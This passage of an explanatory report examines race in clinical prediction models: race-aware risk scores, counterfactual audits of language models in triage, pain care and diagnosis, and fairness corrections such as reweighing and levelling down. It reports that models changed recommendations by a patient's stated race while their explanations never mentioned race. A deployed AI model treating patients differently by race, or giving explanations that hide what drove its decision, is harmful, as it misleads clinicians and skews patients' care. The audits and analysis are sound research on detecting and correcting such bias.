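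Direct measures are often missing from the data. In the Medicaid records that Patel, Baum and Basu (2024) used in *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, race was missing for 24% of people, income for 46% and whether they spoke English for 85%. Adding social measures to the study's best model, which already included detailed medical histories and race, raised its AUC only from 0.783 to 0.795.

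In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Manski agreed that better measures will eventually replace race, perhaps in 20 years. David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine who co-wrote the 2020 critique of race adjustment, replied that people had been saying so for 20 years without doing the work, because "it's so easy just to use race". Both may be right, since a race term can improve today's predictions and also make developers less likely to look for something better.

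Jones also objected that racial categories are too crude. Barack Obama identifies as Black but has no West African ancestry, so an adjustment that reflects a gene variant common in West Africa could mislead his doctor. Manski accepts that the categories miss such differences but argues that they still improve predictions on average. They do so only if clinics classify patients the same way the model's study did. Khor and colleagues took race partly from birth certificates and preferred language, which may not match what a patient tells a receptionist. They also excluded multiracial patients because there were too few, so their model can't give those patients a race-aware prediction.

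A biased label can make a race-aware model worse than a race-blind one. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in Black patients, a model given patients' race can learn to give Black patients lower scores. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* describes a similar risk in emergency departments. Models there predict whether doctors will admit a patient, so the label reflects doctors' decisions as well as illness, and including race may lead to underestimates for some groups. The paper suggests that race may be more useful for auditing such models than as an input. Supporters of race-aware models largely accept this point. Manski cites advice from Obermeyer and others that race can help when the label is right, but developers should fix a biased label first.

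Better average accuracy can also hide losses in some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a test for any model that uses group characteristics. Let h_g be the model's predictions for group g, h₀ those of a model without group characteristics, and R_g the error rate in group g. For every group g and every other group k, the model should satisfy

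R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k)

Each group should get predictions at least as good as it would if the model didn't know which group its members belonged to, or if they said they belonged to another group.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried this on a model for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Adding age and sex cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These groups were small, so the increases amount to about three more errors among the women and one more among the men. Such increases can arise because a simple model adds one amount for age and another for sex, even if their combined effect differs from the sum. A developer can fix this by using the version without group characteristics for any group whose error rate rises.

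In Khor's study, the overall false negative rate hardly changed when the model included race (7.3% against 7.2%), but it more than doubled among White patients. So the claim that race-blind models harm patients of every race doesn't hold for every real model, and developers need to check each group separately.

### Replies that dispute the values

Other critics would object to using race even if it made predictions more accurate for everyone. Siddique and colleagues think the main problem is that using race reinforces the false idea that race is biological. Jones likewise told The EDU Ledger that doctors' use of race "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real".

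There is little evidence on whether race-aware models spread this belief. In *Medical educators' perceptions of race in clinical practice*, a 2020 survey at Georgetown University, 130 of 147 respondents explained why race mattered in clinical care, and some cited race-adjusted heart and kidney calculations. Teachers evidently use these tools as examples, but the survey can't show that the tools changed anyone's beliefs.

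Manski answers that a predictor doesn't have to be biological, or even a cause. A woman whose mother had breast cancer is at higher risk partly because of shared genes and partly because of a shared environment, and doctors use family history without knowing how much each contributes. He challenges opponents to explain why doctors may use every other characteristic they observe but not race, and why the social benefit of omitting it outweighs the harm to patients.

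Briggs, an economist whom Manski and colleagues quote, accepts that the best decisions use every relevant predictor, but replies that race "is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal". Briggs's reasons are that race reflects a mixture of mostly social causes and that medicine has a history of misusing it. According to TechTarget, Siddique's research team concluded that developers should avoid using race, and that those who do use it should explain what it stands for and why.

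Manski and colleagues think the two sides partly want different things. A doctor trying to do the best for a patient has reason to use race, while someone who mainly wants to reduce racial inequality may accept some loss of accuracy. But in several of the examples above, including race would direct more care to Black patients, so the two aims don't always conflict. People who want to reduce inequality may have more reason to include race in a bowel cancer model than in a lung test.

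Paulus and Kent argue that much of the reluctance to use race comes from polar decisions, where everyone wants the same result, such as decisions about loans, prison and scarce organs. They see less reason for concern when a patient is deciding whether to take a statin. But case studies by Coots and colleagues suggest that including race does little good in such personal decisions and much more when care is scarce, which is where the moral objection to using it is strongest.

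Another objection is that patients may lose trust in doctors who use their race. When Manski wrote, he knew of no research on how many Americans took offence at the practice. Diao, Movva and colleagues have since surveyed 1,750 US adults for *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (2025). About 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. Among Black respondents, 29% wanted it left out, as did 30% of Hispanic respondents and 17% of both White and Asian respondents.

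The survey also suggests that replacing race with social measures might not increase trust. For an imaginary cancer risk calculator, 9% of respondents were uncomfortable with the use of race, compared with 22% for postal district and 39% for income. When asked about how doctors might use race, 8% were uncomfortable if the doctor discussed how and why it was part of the calculation, but 31% were uncomfortable if the doctor used it without asking. Yet only about 9% could remember a doctor ever telling them that their race had played a part in a medical decision.

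## Language models that are told a patient's race

A risk score gives each patient one number, which an auditor can check against what later happens. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes answers to almost any question, so a doctor might use the same model to suggest diagnoses, choose a painkiller and summarise long notes. Developers train these models first to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, then to produce replies that people rate highly. The models aren't trained to predict a label such as next year's costs, so the remedy for Impact Pro, replacing a bad label with a better one, has no direct equivalent.

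Impact Pro was never given a patient's race, and a clinical equation either has a race term or doesn't, but a language model can pick up race from anything the doctor types. The notes may state it, as in "a 47-year-old Black male", or only suggest it through the patient's name or neighbourhood, and in both cases there is no race coefficient to inspect or delete.

### Changing one word

Researchers mostly look for bias in language models with a counterfactual test, which gives a model the same case twice with only the patient's stated race changed. A typical test goes like this:

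1. Write a short case, or take one from hospital records, and leave out race.
2. Make a copy for each group, changing only the description: "a 47-year-old White male", "a 47-year-old Black male".
3. Give the model each copy in a separate conversation and ask for an answer in a fixed form, such as a triage level from 1 to 5.
4. Repeat each copy several times, because the model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently.
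5. Count the pairs in which the answer changes (the flip rate), and note which group each change favours.

Audits of risk scores have to allow for differences in illness between groups. When a language model is given two copies of a case that differ only in the patient's stated race, the illness is the same, so a consistent difference in its answers must come from the stated race. But the test doesn't show which answer is right, so a model that sent a heart attack patient home in both copies would pass.

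### Early findings

The first studies found that models repeated debunked claims about race. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each. Every model gave some debunked race-based answers, and the answers varied between attempts. According to *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, a later study of chatbots and cancer, the errors concerned lung capacity, kidney function and skin thickness.

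Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to invent patients with particular diseases, and it overstated the share of Black patients for conditions such as sarcoidosis and prostate cancer. When they changed the patient's race in real cases, GPT-4 ranked the possible diagnoses differently. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. The difference in predicted costs resembles the spending gap at the hospital Obermeyer studied.

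In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a far larger test in Nature Medicine. It covered nine models, 1,000 emergency cases and 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers also used a version of each case with no background label and a baseline from physicians.

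The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the results, puts mental health recommendations for LGBTQIA+ subgroups at about six to seven times the rate for other groups. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes. The label "Black" therefore tended to bring more care, which isn't always a benefit, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks.

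Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found that its decisions varied with the patient's background at least as much as GPT-4o's. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested twelve models on 100 invented cases of dizziness. The patient's background had the largest effects in ambiguous cases, which is unsurprising because a clear diagnosis leaves less room for other factors.

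### How often would the answer change anyway?

A flip rate means little unless you know how often the model changes its answer when nothing about the patient changes. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this in August and September 2026 with FairMedAgent, a testing tool that takes a model through an emergency visit in stages, from triage to tests, prescribing and paperwork. In one case, the blood test and heart tracing suggested a heart attack. The model was given exactly the same text twice and recommended intensive care only once.

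Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 cases ten times each. Repeated answers from their main model, listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 8.7% of comparisons, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care but 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, a question for which the researchers gave the model no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

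A flip rate of 8% between a Black and a White version could therefore be pure noise. But a flip rate no higher than the floor doesn't show that race has no effect either. Let p be the probability that the model recommends admission for the White version of a case, and q the probability for the Black version. The expected flip rate is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The first two terms come from random variation between runs, and only the last comes from race. Suppose the model admits the White version 50% of the time and the Black version 60% of the time. The three terms are then 25%, 24% and 1%, which add up to a flip rate of 50%. An auditor who ran the White version twice would also see the answer change 50% of the time, and might conclude that race made no difference.

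The flip rate does not show the direction of the changes. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would admit only the Black patient in about 300 and only the White patient in about 200, whereas noise alone would split the changes evenly. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing whether changes go more often in one direction, reporting each type of decision separately, and measuring the floor for both versions.

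The researchers' pilot shows how easily random variation can look like bias. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid altered 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description altered 5. The pilot had only four cases and an error in its wording, and the researchers do not claim that it shows a racial disparity.

Most models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Setting it to zero eliminated the disagreements in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but not in a model they accessed over the internet. An audit at zero can mislead if the hospital uses a higher setting. For example, if a model in ordinary use recommended admission 51% of the time for one group and 49% for another, the two groups would fare almost the same, but at zero the model would always recommend admission for the first group and never for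 the second.

### The pain audit of November 2026

*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) reports that doctors undertreat Black patients' pain compared with White patients' in every setting. Language models may have inherited this bias, because they learned from text that such a health system helped to produce.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The researchers ran some models in more than one configuration, for example with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations. The patients had cancer, broken bones, kidney stones and other painful conditions. Each case came in eight versions, for men and women of four races, and the text either stated the patient's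 race or only gave a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment, and the researchers compared every group with White men.

The audit did not find the pattern seen in humans. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction applied within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest difference in treatment was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men.

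The study provides strong evidence about pain ratings and weaker evidence about opioids. The first part used only six cases, and the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. In the second part, about half of the configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, so the cases may have been too clear-cut for race to matter much. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also small and cheap, and the companies' strongest models might behave differently.

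The audit shows two ways such a test can go wrong. In a trial run, the cases stated how patients rated their own pain, and the models mostly copied that number, so the run did not test their own judgement. Later, when names were the only clue to race, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than White men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The model rated Todd Walsh's pain much like that of the other patients. Had the researchers used only one name per group, they could have mistaken the effect of one name for racial bias.

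The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's race did. Gemma 3 recommended the higher opioid dose for 6% of White men, while a small Llama model did so for 93%. The rate for the same Gemma model rose to 31% when the researchers accessed it through a different service at higher numerical precision. A hospital would therefore need to audit the exact setup it plans to use.

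### Teams of models

Some developers combine several models in the hope that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also corrects bias. Five copies of one model read an emergency case and each chose a triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then revised their answers over two rounds after reading some or all of the other copies' answers, and a final step produced the team's decision. The researchers tested all 20 combinations of five models and four patterns of who could read whose answers, running each combination three times on 120 cases from real hospital records.

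In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams gave the Black versions more urgent triage on average, and in the other three there was no difference. The average gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. For example, when teams of Qwen3 models could read all of each other's answers, they gave both versions the same level in 331 of 360 pairs. They rated the Black version more urgent in 23 pairs and the White version more urgent in 6.

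The 60 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same cases and five models. Wang and colleagues also report neither confidence intervals nor an instability floor. Noise is still an unlikely explanation, because the changes in triage before any discussion favoured the Black version by ratios from 2.4:1 to 9:1, depending on the model.

Discussion made the gap larger in 12 of the 20 combinations and smaller in 7. It can't be relied on to remove a tendency that every model in the team shares, since none has access to the others' decisions for the same patient under a different label. Reading the models' explanations doesn't help either, because none of the 1,983 explanations that two of the models gave when asked about the unequal decisions mentioned race. A doctor looking at one patient's record would see only that the models had agreed on a reasonable answer.

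### One patient, three explanations

One case was a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a medical procedure. He had no other symptoms but had once had a sudden cardiac arrest. A team of five copies of Qwen3 rated the case level 3 (urgent) when the patient was described as White and level 2 (emergent) when he was described as Black. Two of the copies had first rated the Black version level 3 as well, but they switched after reading the others' answers.

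The difference could reflect a stereotype. The model may have learned a loose association between Black patients and severe illness that is irrelevant to this man, much as GPT-4 exaggerated how many people with certain diseases are Black.

It could also reflect a real difference in disease rates. Black men with this history may be more likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or to have another cardiac arrest. The word "Black" would then help predict risk, and the dispute would again be over whether race is a legitimate predictor.

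Or the model may be compensating for undertreatment. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White patients to be triaged as less urgent than they should have been. A model could have learned to rate Black patients as more urgent from writing about such inequalities, or from training that rewards careful replies about race. This might even improve accuracy if staff record fewer of Black patients' symptoms, because a note that lists only fever would then be less reassuring for a Black patient.

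To tell these apart, a researcher would first rerun the case many times, because the result from a single pair of answers could be due to chance. In another case from the study, the same kind of team treated the two versions differently in two runs and identically in the third.

Researchers could then use hospital records to test whether disease rates explain the model's lean. They would check whether, among real patients with similar notes and a fever after a procedure, Black patients became seriously ill more often. If so, the lean should also depend on the disease, and reverse for conditions in which White patients face the higher risk. The overall results don't look that disease-specific. The teams also gave more urgent triage to Hispanic and Asian versions in nearly every combination, and ordered slightly more tests, scans and pain relief for Black versions.

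Telling a stereotype from compensation is harder. A stereotype would probably affect unwelcome decisions, such as the mental health assessments that models recommended for LGBTQIA+ patients, as well as helpful ones. Compensation would probably be strongest where human care falls short. If compensation comes from the later stage of training, in which developers shape a model's replies, it should be weaker in the version from before that stage. Researchers could check this with models whose developers publish both versions.

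Young and Matthews suspect that this kind of training explains the small advantage for Black patients in their audit, but they did not test the idea. The advantage was weaker when only a name suggested race. For now, a general tendency to recommend slightly more care when the text says a patient is Black fits the recent results better than knowledge of particular diseases does. It is unclear whether that tendency began as a stereotype or as compensation.

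Even when compensation is well founded, moving one patient up the queue in an emergency department makes others wait. Wang and colleagues argue that favouring either group is harmful, since care should depend on what a patient needs. But equal treatment could mean assigning both men level 2 or both level 3. In 60 cases with a recorded triage level, all five models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had. In four of the models, rating Black patients as more urgent brought their ratings slightly closer to the hospital's. It may therefore be better to raise the urgency ratings for the White versions of the cases than to lower them for the Black versions, although the hospital's decisions could be biased too.

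### Attempted remedies

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to make the model fairer. They instructed it to be fair at the final step only, warned it about stereotypes at every step, or removed race from the text used in the final step. In the fourth approach, each of the five copies of the model read a different version of the patient's description: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unlabelled.

The table shows how much more urgent the Black version's triage was, in levels, when every copy could read all the others' answers.

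| Model | No remedy | Fairness instruction at the end | Race removed at the end | Warning at every step | Five different versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mistral | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.050 | −0.006 |
| MedGemma | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.008 |
| Llama | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

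Changing only the final step did little to reduce the difference, because it was already present in the triage levels the copies had chosen. The warning backfired in 17 of the 20 combinations, perhaps because it drew attention to race, though the study doesn't establish why.

The last column measures how far apart the copy reading the Black version and the copy reading the White version still were after the discussion. Its apparent success is not a result about the team's decisions, because a team that reads all five versions makes one decision per patient, which leaves no separate Black and White decisions to compare. When each copy could read only the one before it, the gap between the two copies was often larger than the original gap.

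A simpler remedy, giving all five copies a case that didn't mention race, worked as well. The gap disappeared by definition, and accuracy hardly changed. Hospitals could also leave out race wherever it isn't relevant to the decision, but clues such as names would remain. Wang and colleagues suggest that their five-version method could help with those clues, but they tested only explicit labels.

Another approach, called retrieval, is to have the model look up medical information before it answers. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, gave five models ten emergency cases with the patient's race changed, and compared how highly they ranked the diagnoses that experts thought most important. Grok 3's rankings differed significantly by race in eight comparisons, Llama 3.3's in four and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in two. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences.

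The researchers then gave DeepSeek V3 access to web search and a collection of cases with experts' lists of diagnoses. The average difference in rank between races fell from 0.26 to about 0.16 of a place. This is weak evidence that retrieval reduces bias, because they chose a model that had already shown no significant bias. The collection also held the same kind of expert lists that they used to mark the answers, so the model may have looked up some answers instead of reasoning with less bias.

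*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, gives a more optimistic account of changing the instructions, reporting that this and other methods of reducing bias "showed promise". The triage results are a reason to measure the effect of any new instruction before relying on it, since a sensible warning can widen the gap.

### From written cases to real patients

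Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written cases. Real notes are longer and messier, and they reveal race in ways that changing one word doesn't test. A model could ignore the word "Black" and still respond to a postcode or a nurse's sceptical tone. Young and Matthews cite studies of emergency triage in which a single stigmatising sentence, a psychiatric history or homelessness changed the answers. One of those studies found no harmful effect of race itself, but Black patients could still be disadvantaged if their notes contain such details more often.

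Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models which of two patients should get priority for treatment, then added a sentence about the patients' backgrounds, for instance that one came from a minority group. In half of the 32 comparisons, the effect of that sentence depended on whether the model was shown its earlier answer. Showing GPT-5-mini its earlier answer increased the shift towards the patient with the named background in five of eight comparisons, while doing the same for DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly reduced the shift. Tests that start a new conversation for every question may therefore misrepresent how an assistant behaves in a long conversation with a doctor.

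Doctors may ignore a model's bad suggestion, but they can't easily spot a bias that appears only when two versions of the same patient are compared. None of these studies followed patients whose doctors had used a model, so none can show how many people got worse or better care because of one.

A hospital could learn more by running a model on its own patient notes without showing doctors the answers. It could change the stated race in copies of those notes, measure the instability floor, and compare the model's advice with what happened to the patients. That would combine the counterfactual test with the outcome data that auditors use for risk scores. Mount Sinai said in 2025 that its researchers planned to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals.

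## Correction methods and the harm they can do

Correcting a model's unequal treatment of groups is harder than detecting it in an audit, and a careless correction can leave patients worse off. Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the bias in Impact Pro by changing its label. Developers who already have a sound label, or can't get a better one, usually use one of four statistical corrections.

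| Correction | What it changes | Whose race the developer or hospital must know | What it can equalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or rebalancing the data | How much each patient counts in training | Past patients | Each group's influence on the model |
| Fairness constraint | The goal of training | Past patients | Any statistic the developer chooses, such as the false negative rate |
| Recalibration by group | The scores | Past patients and each new one | What a score means |
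| Separate thresholds | The cut-off for action | Past patients and each new one | The share flagged, or an error rate |

### Reweighting the data

If Black patients make up 5% of the training data, a developer can count each of them 19 times, which gives them as much total influence as all other patients combined. Rebalancing has a similar effect, but it copies records from the small group or drops records from the large one. Either method can help when a model performs poorly for a group because the group is small. But neither adds information about that group, because both use only the records the developer already has.

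A version called reweighing goes further and makes illness look equally common in every group. Each patient's weight is

weight = (group's share of patients × outcome's share of patients) ÷ share of patients with both

In the invented hospital from earlier, 200 of the 1,000 patients in the first group are ill, as are 400 of the 1,000 in the second. An ill patient gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5 in the first group and 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75 in the second. A healthy patient gets 0.875 in the first group and 1.17 in the second. In the weighted data, 30% of each group is ill.

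That may be closer to the truth if doctors have missed a lot of illness in the first group. But if the difference is real, the weights distort the scores. The hospital's software gives 600 patients in the second group a score of 0.6, and 360 of them are ill. After reweighing, they count as 270 ill patients and 280 healthy ones, so a new model that could tell the groups apart would score them at 0.49. A hospital that flagged everyone above 0.5 would flag nobody in the second group. Real scores are more spread out, so the effect would be less abrupt.

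### Adding a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint changes what the training process tries to achieve. In a common version, the developer adds a penalty and trains the model to minimise

average error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the gap is penalized in training. At zero, there is no penalty. A higher λ favors a smaller gap, even if the model makes more errors.

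In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested such penalties on the records of 198,644 hospital patients at Stanford, about 8.1 million people in an Optum insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. Their models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. They compared groups by race, sex and age, across 25 combinations of database, outcome and characteristic, and tried ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10.

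With few exceptions, penalising differences in error rates made the models perform worse for every group, and performance fell further as the penalty's weight, λ, increased. The scores also tended to become less well calibrated. Sometimes the penalty didn't narrow the gap it targeted. In the Stanford readmission model, a penalty meant to bring together the scores of men and women who were later readmitted produced a larger gap at its highest setting (0.0069) than there was with no penalty (0.0056).

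Penalties that made the groups' scores more similar, regardless of who was ill, had more varied effects. One of them raised the readmission model's AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. But the test data included only about 780 Black patients, roughly 45 of whom were readmitted, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Black patients were a separate group in only three of the 25 combinations, because the insurance database had no information on race and the intensive care data had too few outcomes to separate anyone except White patients from the rest. Pfohl and colleagues also acknowledge that penalties may do more damage than methods that impose a fixed limit on the gap. Their study is good evidence that penalising error rates usually harms a clinical model, but it can't establish how much harm Black patients in particular would suffer.

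A constraint can do even more damage if the model can't tell the groups apart. Suppose the invented hospital has to treat everyone with the same score alike. Let u be the share of patients scoring 0.6 whom it flags, and v the share of patients scoring 0.1. The false negative rates are then

first group: 1 − 0.6u − 0.4v

second group: 1 − 0.9u − 0.1v

These are equal only when u = v, which means the hospital flags the same share of high scorers and low scorers. To do that, it would have to ignore the scores and hold a lottery. If it still flagged 800 people, it would miss 60% of the ill patients in both groups, instead of 40% and 10%. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) warn in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that when a model can't reliably infer who belongs to which group, a fairness method may reach equality by making results worse for everybody.

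### Recalibrating by group

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. The developer compares past scores with what happened to the patients and fits a formula such as

logit(new score) = a + b × logit(old score)

with separate values of a and b for each group. As long as b is positive, patients keep their order within their own group, and only their position relative to other groups changes.

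Recalibration suits a model in which the same score corresponds to different actual risks in different groups. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* describes a model, trained on all patients together, that put some Black patients' five-year risk at about 28% when almost 36% of them had the outcome. Instead of recalibrating, the researchers took the more drastic step of building a separate model for each race, and predictions then came much closer to outcomes. Among Black patients with a predicted risk of about 30%, roughly 33% had the outcome. But separate models need a lot of data, and in Khor's bowel cancer study they ranked patients less accurately in every group. Recalibration estimates only two numbers per group, so it should work better for small groups.

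In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, a single recalibration for all patients improved the average accuracy of the predicted risks but widened the differences in calibration between groups defined by sex, rural residence and unstable housing. Adjusting predictions for specific groups has had better results. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Barda and colleagues repeatedly adjusted a heart disease calculator's predictions for protected groups, and its overall calibration figure improved from 1.247 to 1.039, where 1 is ideal.

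Recalibration doesn't equalise error rates. The invented hospital's scores are already calibrated, so after recalibration the hospital would still miss 40% of the ill patients in one group and 10% in the other.

Recalibration can also make an accurate score wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model without asking why its predictions were off. One of its examples is the Framingham heart disease model, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The researchers who found this replaced the model's average risk factors and disease rates with figures from those groups, but did not discuss the cause of the overestimates.

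The cause matters because the records may be wrong. Suppose doctors diagnose only half of the illness in the invented hospital's second group. Of the 600 patients with a true risk of 60%, 360 would be ill, but the records would show only 180. The correct score of 0.6 would look far too high, and recalibration would cut it to 0.3. The hospital would then stop flagging these patients, including the 180 whose illness doctors had missed.

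### Separate thresholds and levelling down

A hospital can also keep the scores and use a different cut-off for each group. This requires no retraining, and it is the most direct way to equalise an error rate.

The invented hospital could close the gap in false negative rates by raising the second group's rate from 10% to 40%. It would do this by no longer flagging 200 of the 600 patients in that group who score 0.6. This would take help away from 120 sick patients without finding any more sick patients in the first group. At most, it would spare 80 healthy people an unnecessary follow-up.

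The hospital could instead lower the first group's rate from 40% to 10% by flagging 600 of the 800 patients who score 0.1. This would find 60 more sick patients but also raise 540 more false alarms.

Raising the second group's rate is levelling down, because it reaches equality by making results worse for one group without improving them for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the practice to what Jackson, Mississippi, did when it was ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools, which was to close them all. Their medical example is a program that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in White patients. Its developers can narrow the gap by labelling more Black patients high risk, until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by missing more cancers in White patients, which many fairness methods do.

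The reason is that developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the equality rule. The table shows several ways the invented hospital could equalize its false negative rates. "Correct decisions" means the share of all 2,000 patients who are either ill and flagged or healthy and not flagged.

| What the hospital does | False negative rates | Patients flagged | Ill patients found | False alarms | Correct decisions |
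|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no correction | 40% and 10% | 800 | 480 | 320 | 78% |
| Raises the second group's rate | 40% in both | 600 | 360 | 240 | 76% |
| Lowers the first group's rate | 10% in both | 1,400 | 540 | 860 | 54% |
| Moves 150 places between groups | 32.5% in both | 800 | 405 | 395 | 70.5% |
| Holds a lottery | 60% in both | 800 | 240 | 560 | 54% |
| Uses a better test in the first group | 10% in both | 900 | 540 | 360 | 79% |

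A computer programmed to equalise the false negative rates and get as many decisions right as possible, using only the existing scores, would level down. Levelling down gets 76% of decisions right, compared with only 54% for finding more sick patients in the first group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found similar behaviour in two popular free toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, which they ran on standard datasets about income and credit. The toolkits narrowed gaps partly by improving results for the worse-off group and partly by worsening them for the better-off group. Researchers often report only the size of the gap, which hides the better-off group's loss.

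### Minimum standards and their price

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates. For example, a hospital might require its software to find at least 90% of the ill patients in every group. Making one group's results worse would not help the hospital meet that target. The researchers call this approach levelling up and argue that it is the only morally, ethically and legally satisfactory way to make a model fair.

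Levelling up is much better than levelling down when missing an illness is the main danger, but it also leads to more unnecessary follow-ups. At the invented hospital it means following up 600 more people, 540 of them healthy. That may be reasonable if the follow-up is a phone call from a nurse, but a biopsy would harm healthy members of the group that the correction was supposed to help.

Lowering the first group's threshold also treats people with the same risk differently. The hospital would flag most of the first group's patients with a 10% risk but none of the second group's. If catching one illness is worth more than nine false alarms, the hospital should flag everyone with a 10% risk, whatever their group. At this hospital that would mean flagging everybody, which would catch every ill patient and close the gap without separate thresholds. If it is worth less, lowering the first group's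 threshold does more harm than good by the hospital's own standards.

The choice is harder when places are limited. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking something from a better-off group can be justified when people compete for a limited resource and one group has an unfair head start. Suppose the hospital has only 800 places. It can equalise the false negative rates by taking 150 places from high scorers in the second group and giving them to low scorers in the first. The hospital would then find 15 more ill people in the first group and 90 fewer in the second. The first group gains, so this isn't levelling down, but it would be hard to defend unless the scores were wrong.

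They also see a case for levelling down as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences in support of same-sex couples until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled. Similarly, a developer could make a model less accurate for a company's main customers until the company improved it for everyone. In medicine, that protest would lead to missed illness. Refusing to release the model would put the same pressure on the company without harming patients.

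### Does fairness always cost accuracy?

People often describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. At the invented hospital, every correction that relies on the existing scores reduces the share of correct decisions, because the scores are already accurate and the cut-off already produces as many correct decisions as those scores allow.

Better information can equalize false negative rates without reducing accuracy. Suppose a new blood test shows that, of the first group's 800 low scorers, 100 have a 60% risk and the other 700 have a risk of about 3%. If the hospital flags those 100 people, it finds 60 more ill patients and raises 40 more false alarms. The false negative rate is then 10% in both groups, and the share of correct decisions rises from 78% to 79%. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy is unavoidable only when a model already makes the best possible use of the information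 it has.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that fairness methods can reduce accuracy without helping anyone. They tested a range of methods on a large set of celebrity photographs and compared results for people labelled male with results for everyone else. Every existing method they tried lowered average accuracy for both groups.

Their explanation is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so a constraint meant to equalise errors during training has few errors to act on. The gap appears only on new images, where the model does worse for one group than the other. A method can still shrink that gap by damaging the model, because the group with better results has further to fall.

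More varied data worked better. When Zietlow and colleagues added artificial images chosen to help whichever group was doing worst, accuracy for the worse-off group rose slightly, from 85.68% to 85.93%, but the gap in detection rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a change that helped the worse-off group. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its error rate in the worst-off group and collecting more data from that group. Their evidence comes from photographs of faces, not scans or patient records. It also isn't fully independent of the argument against levelling down, because Chris Russell co-wrote both this paper and the one making that argument.

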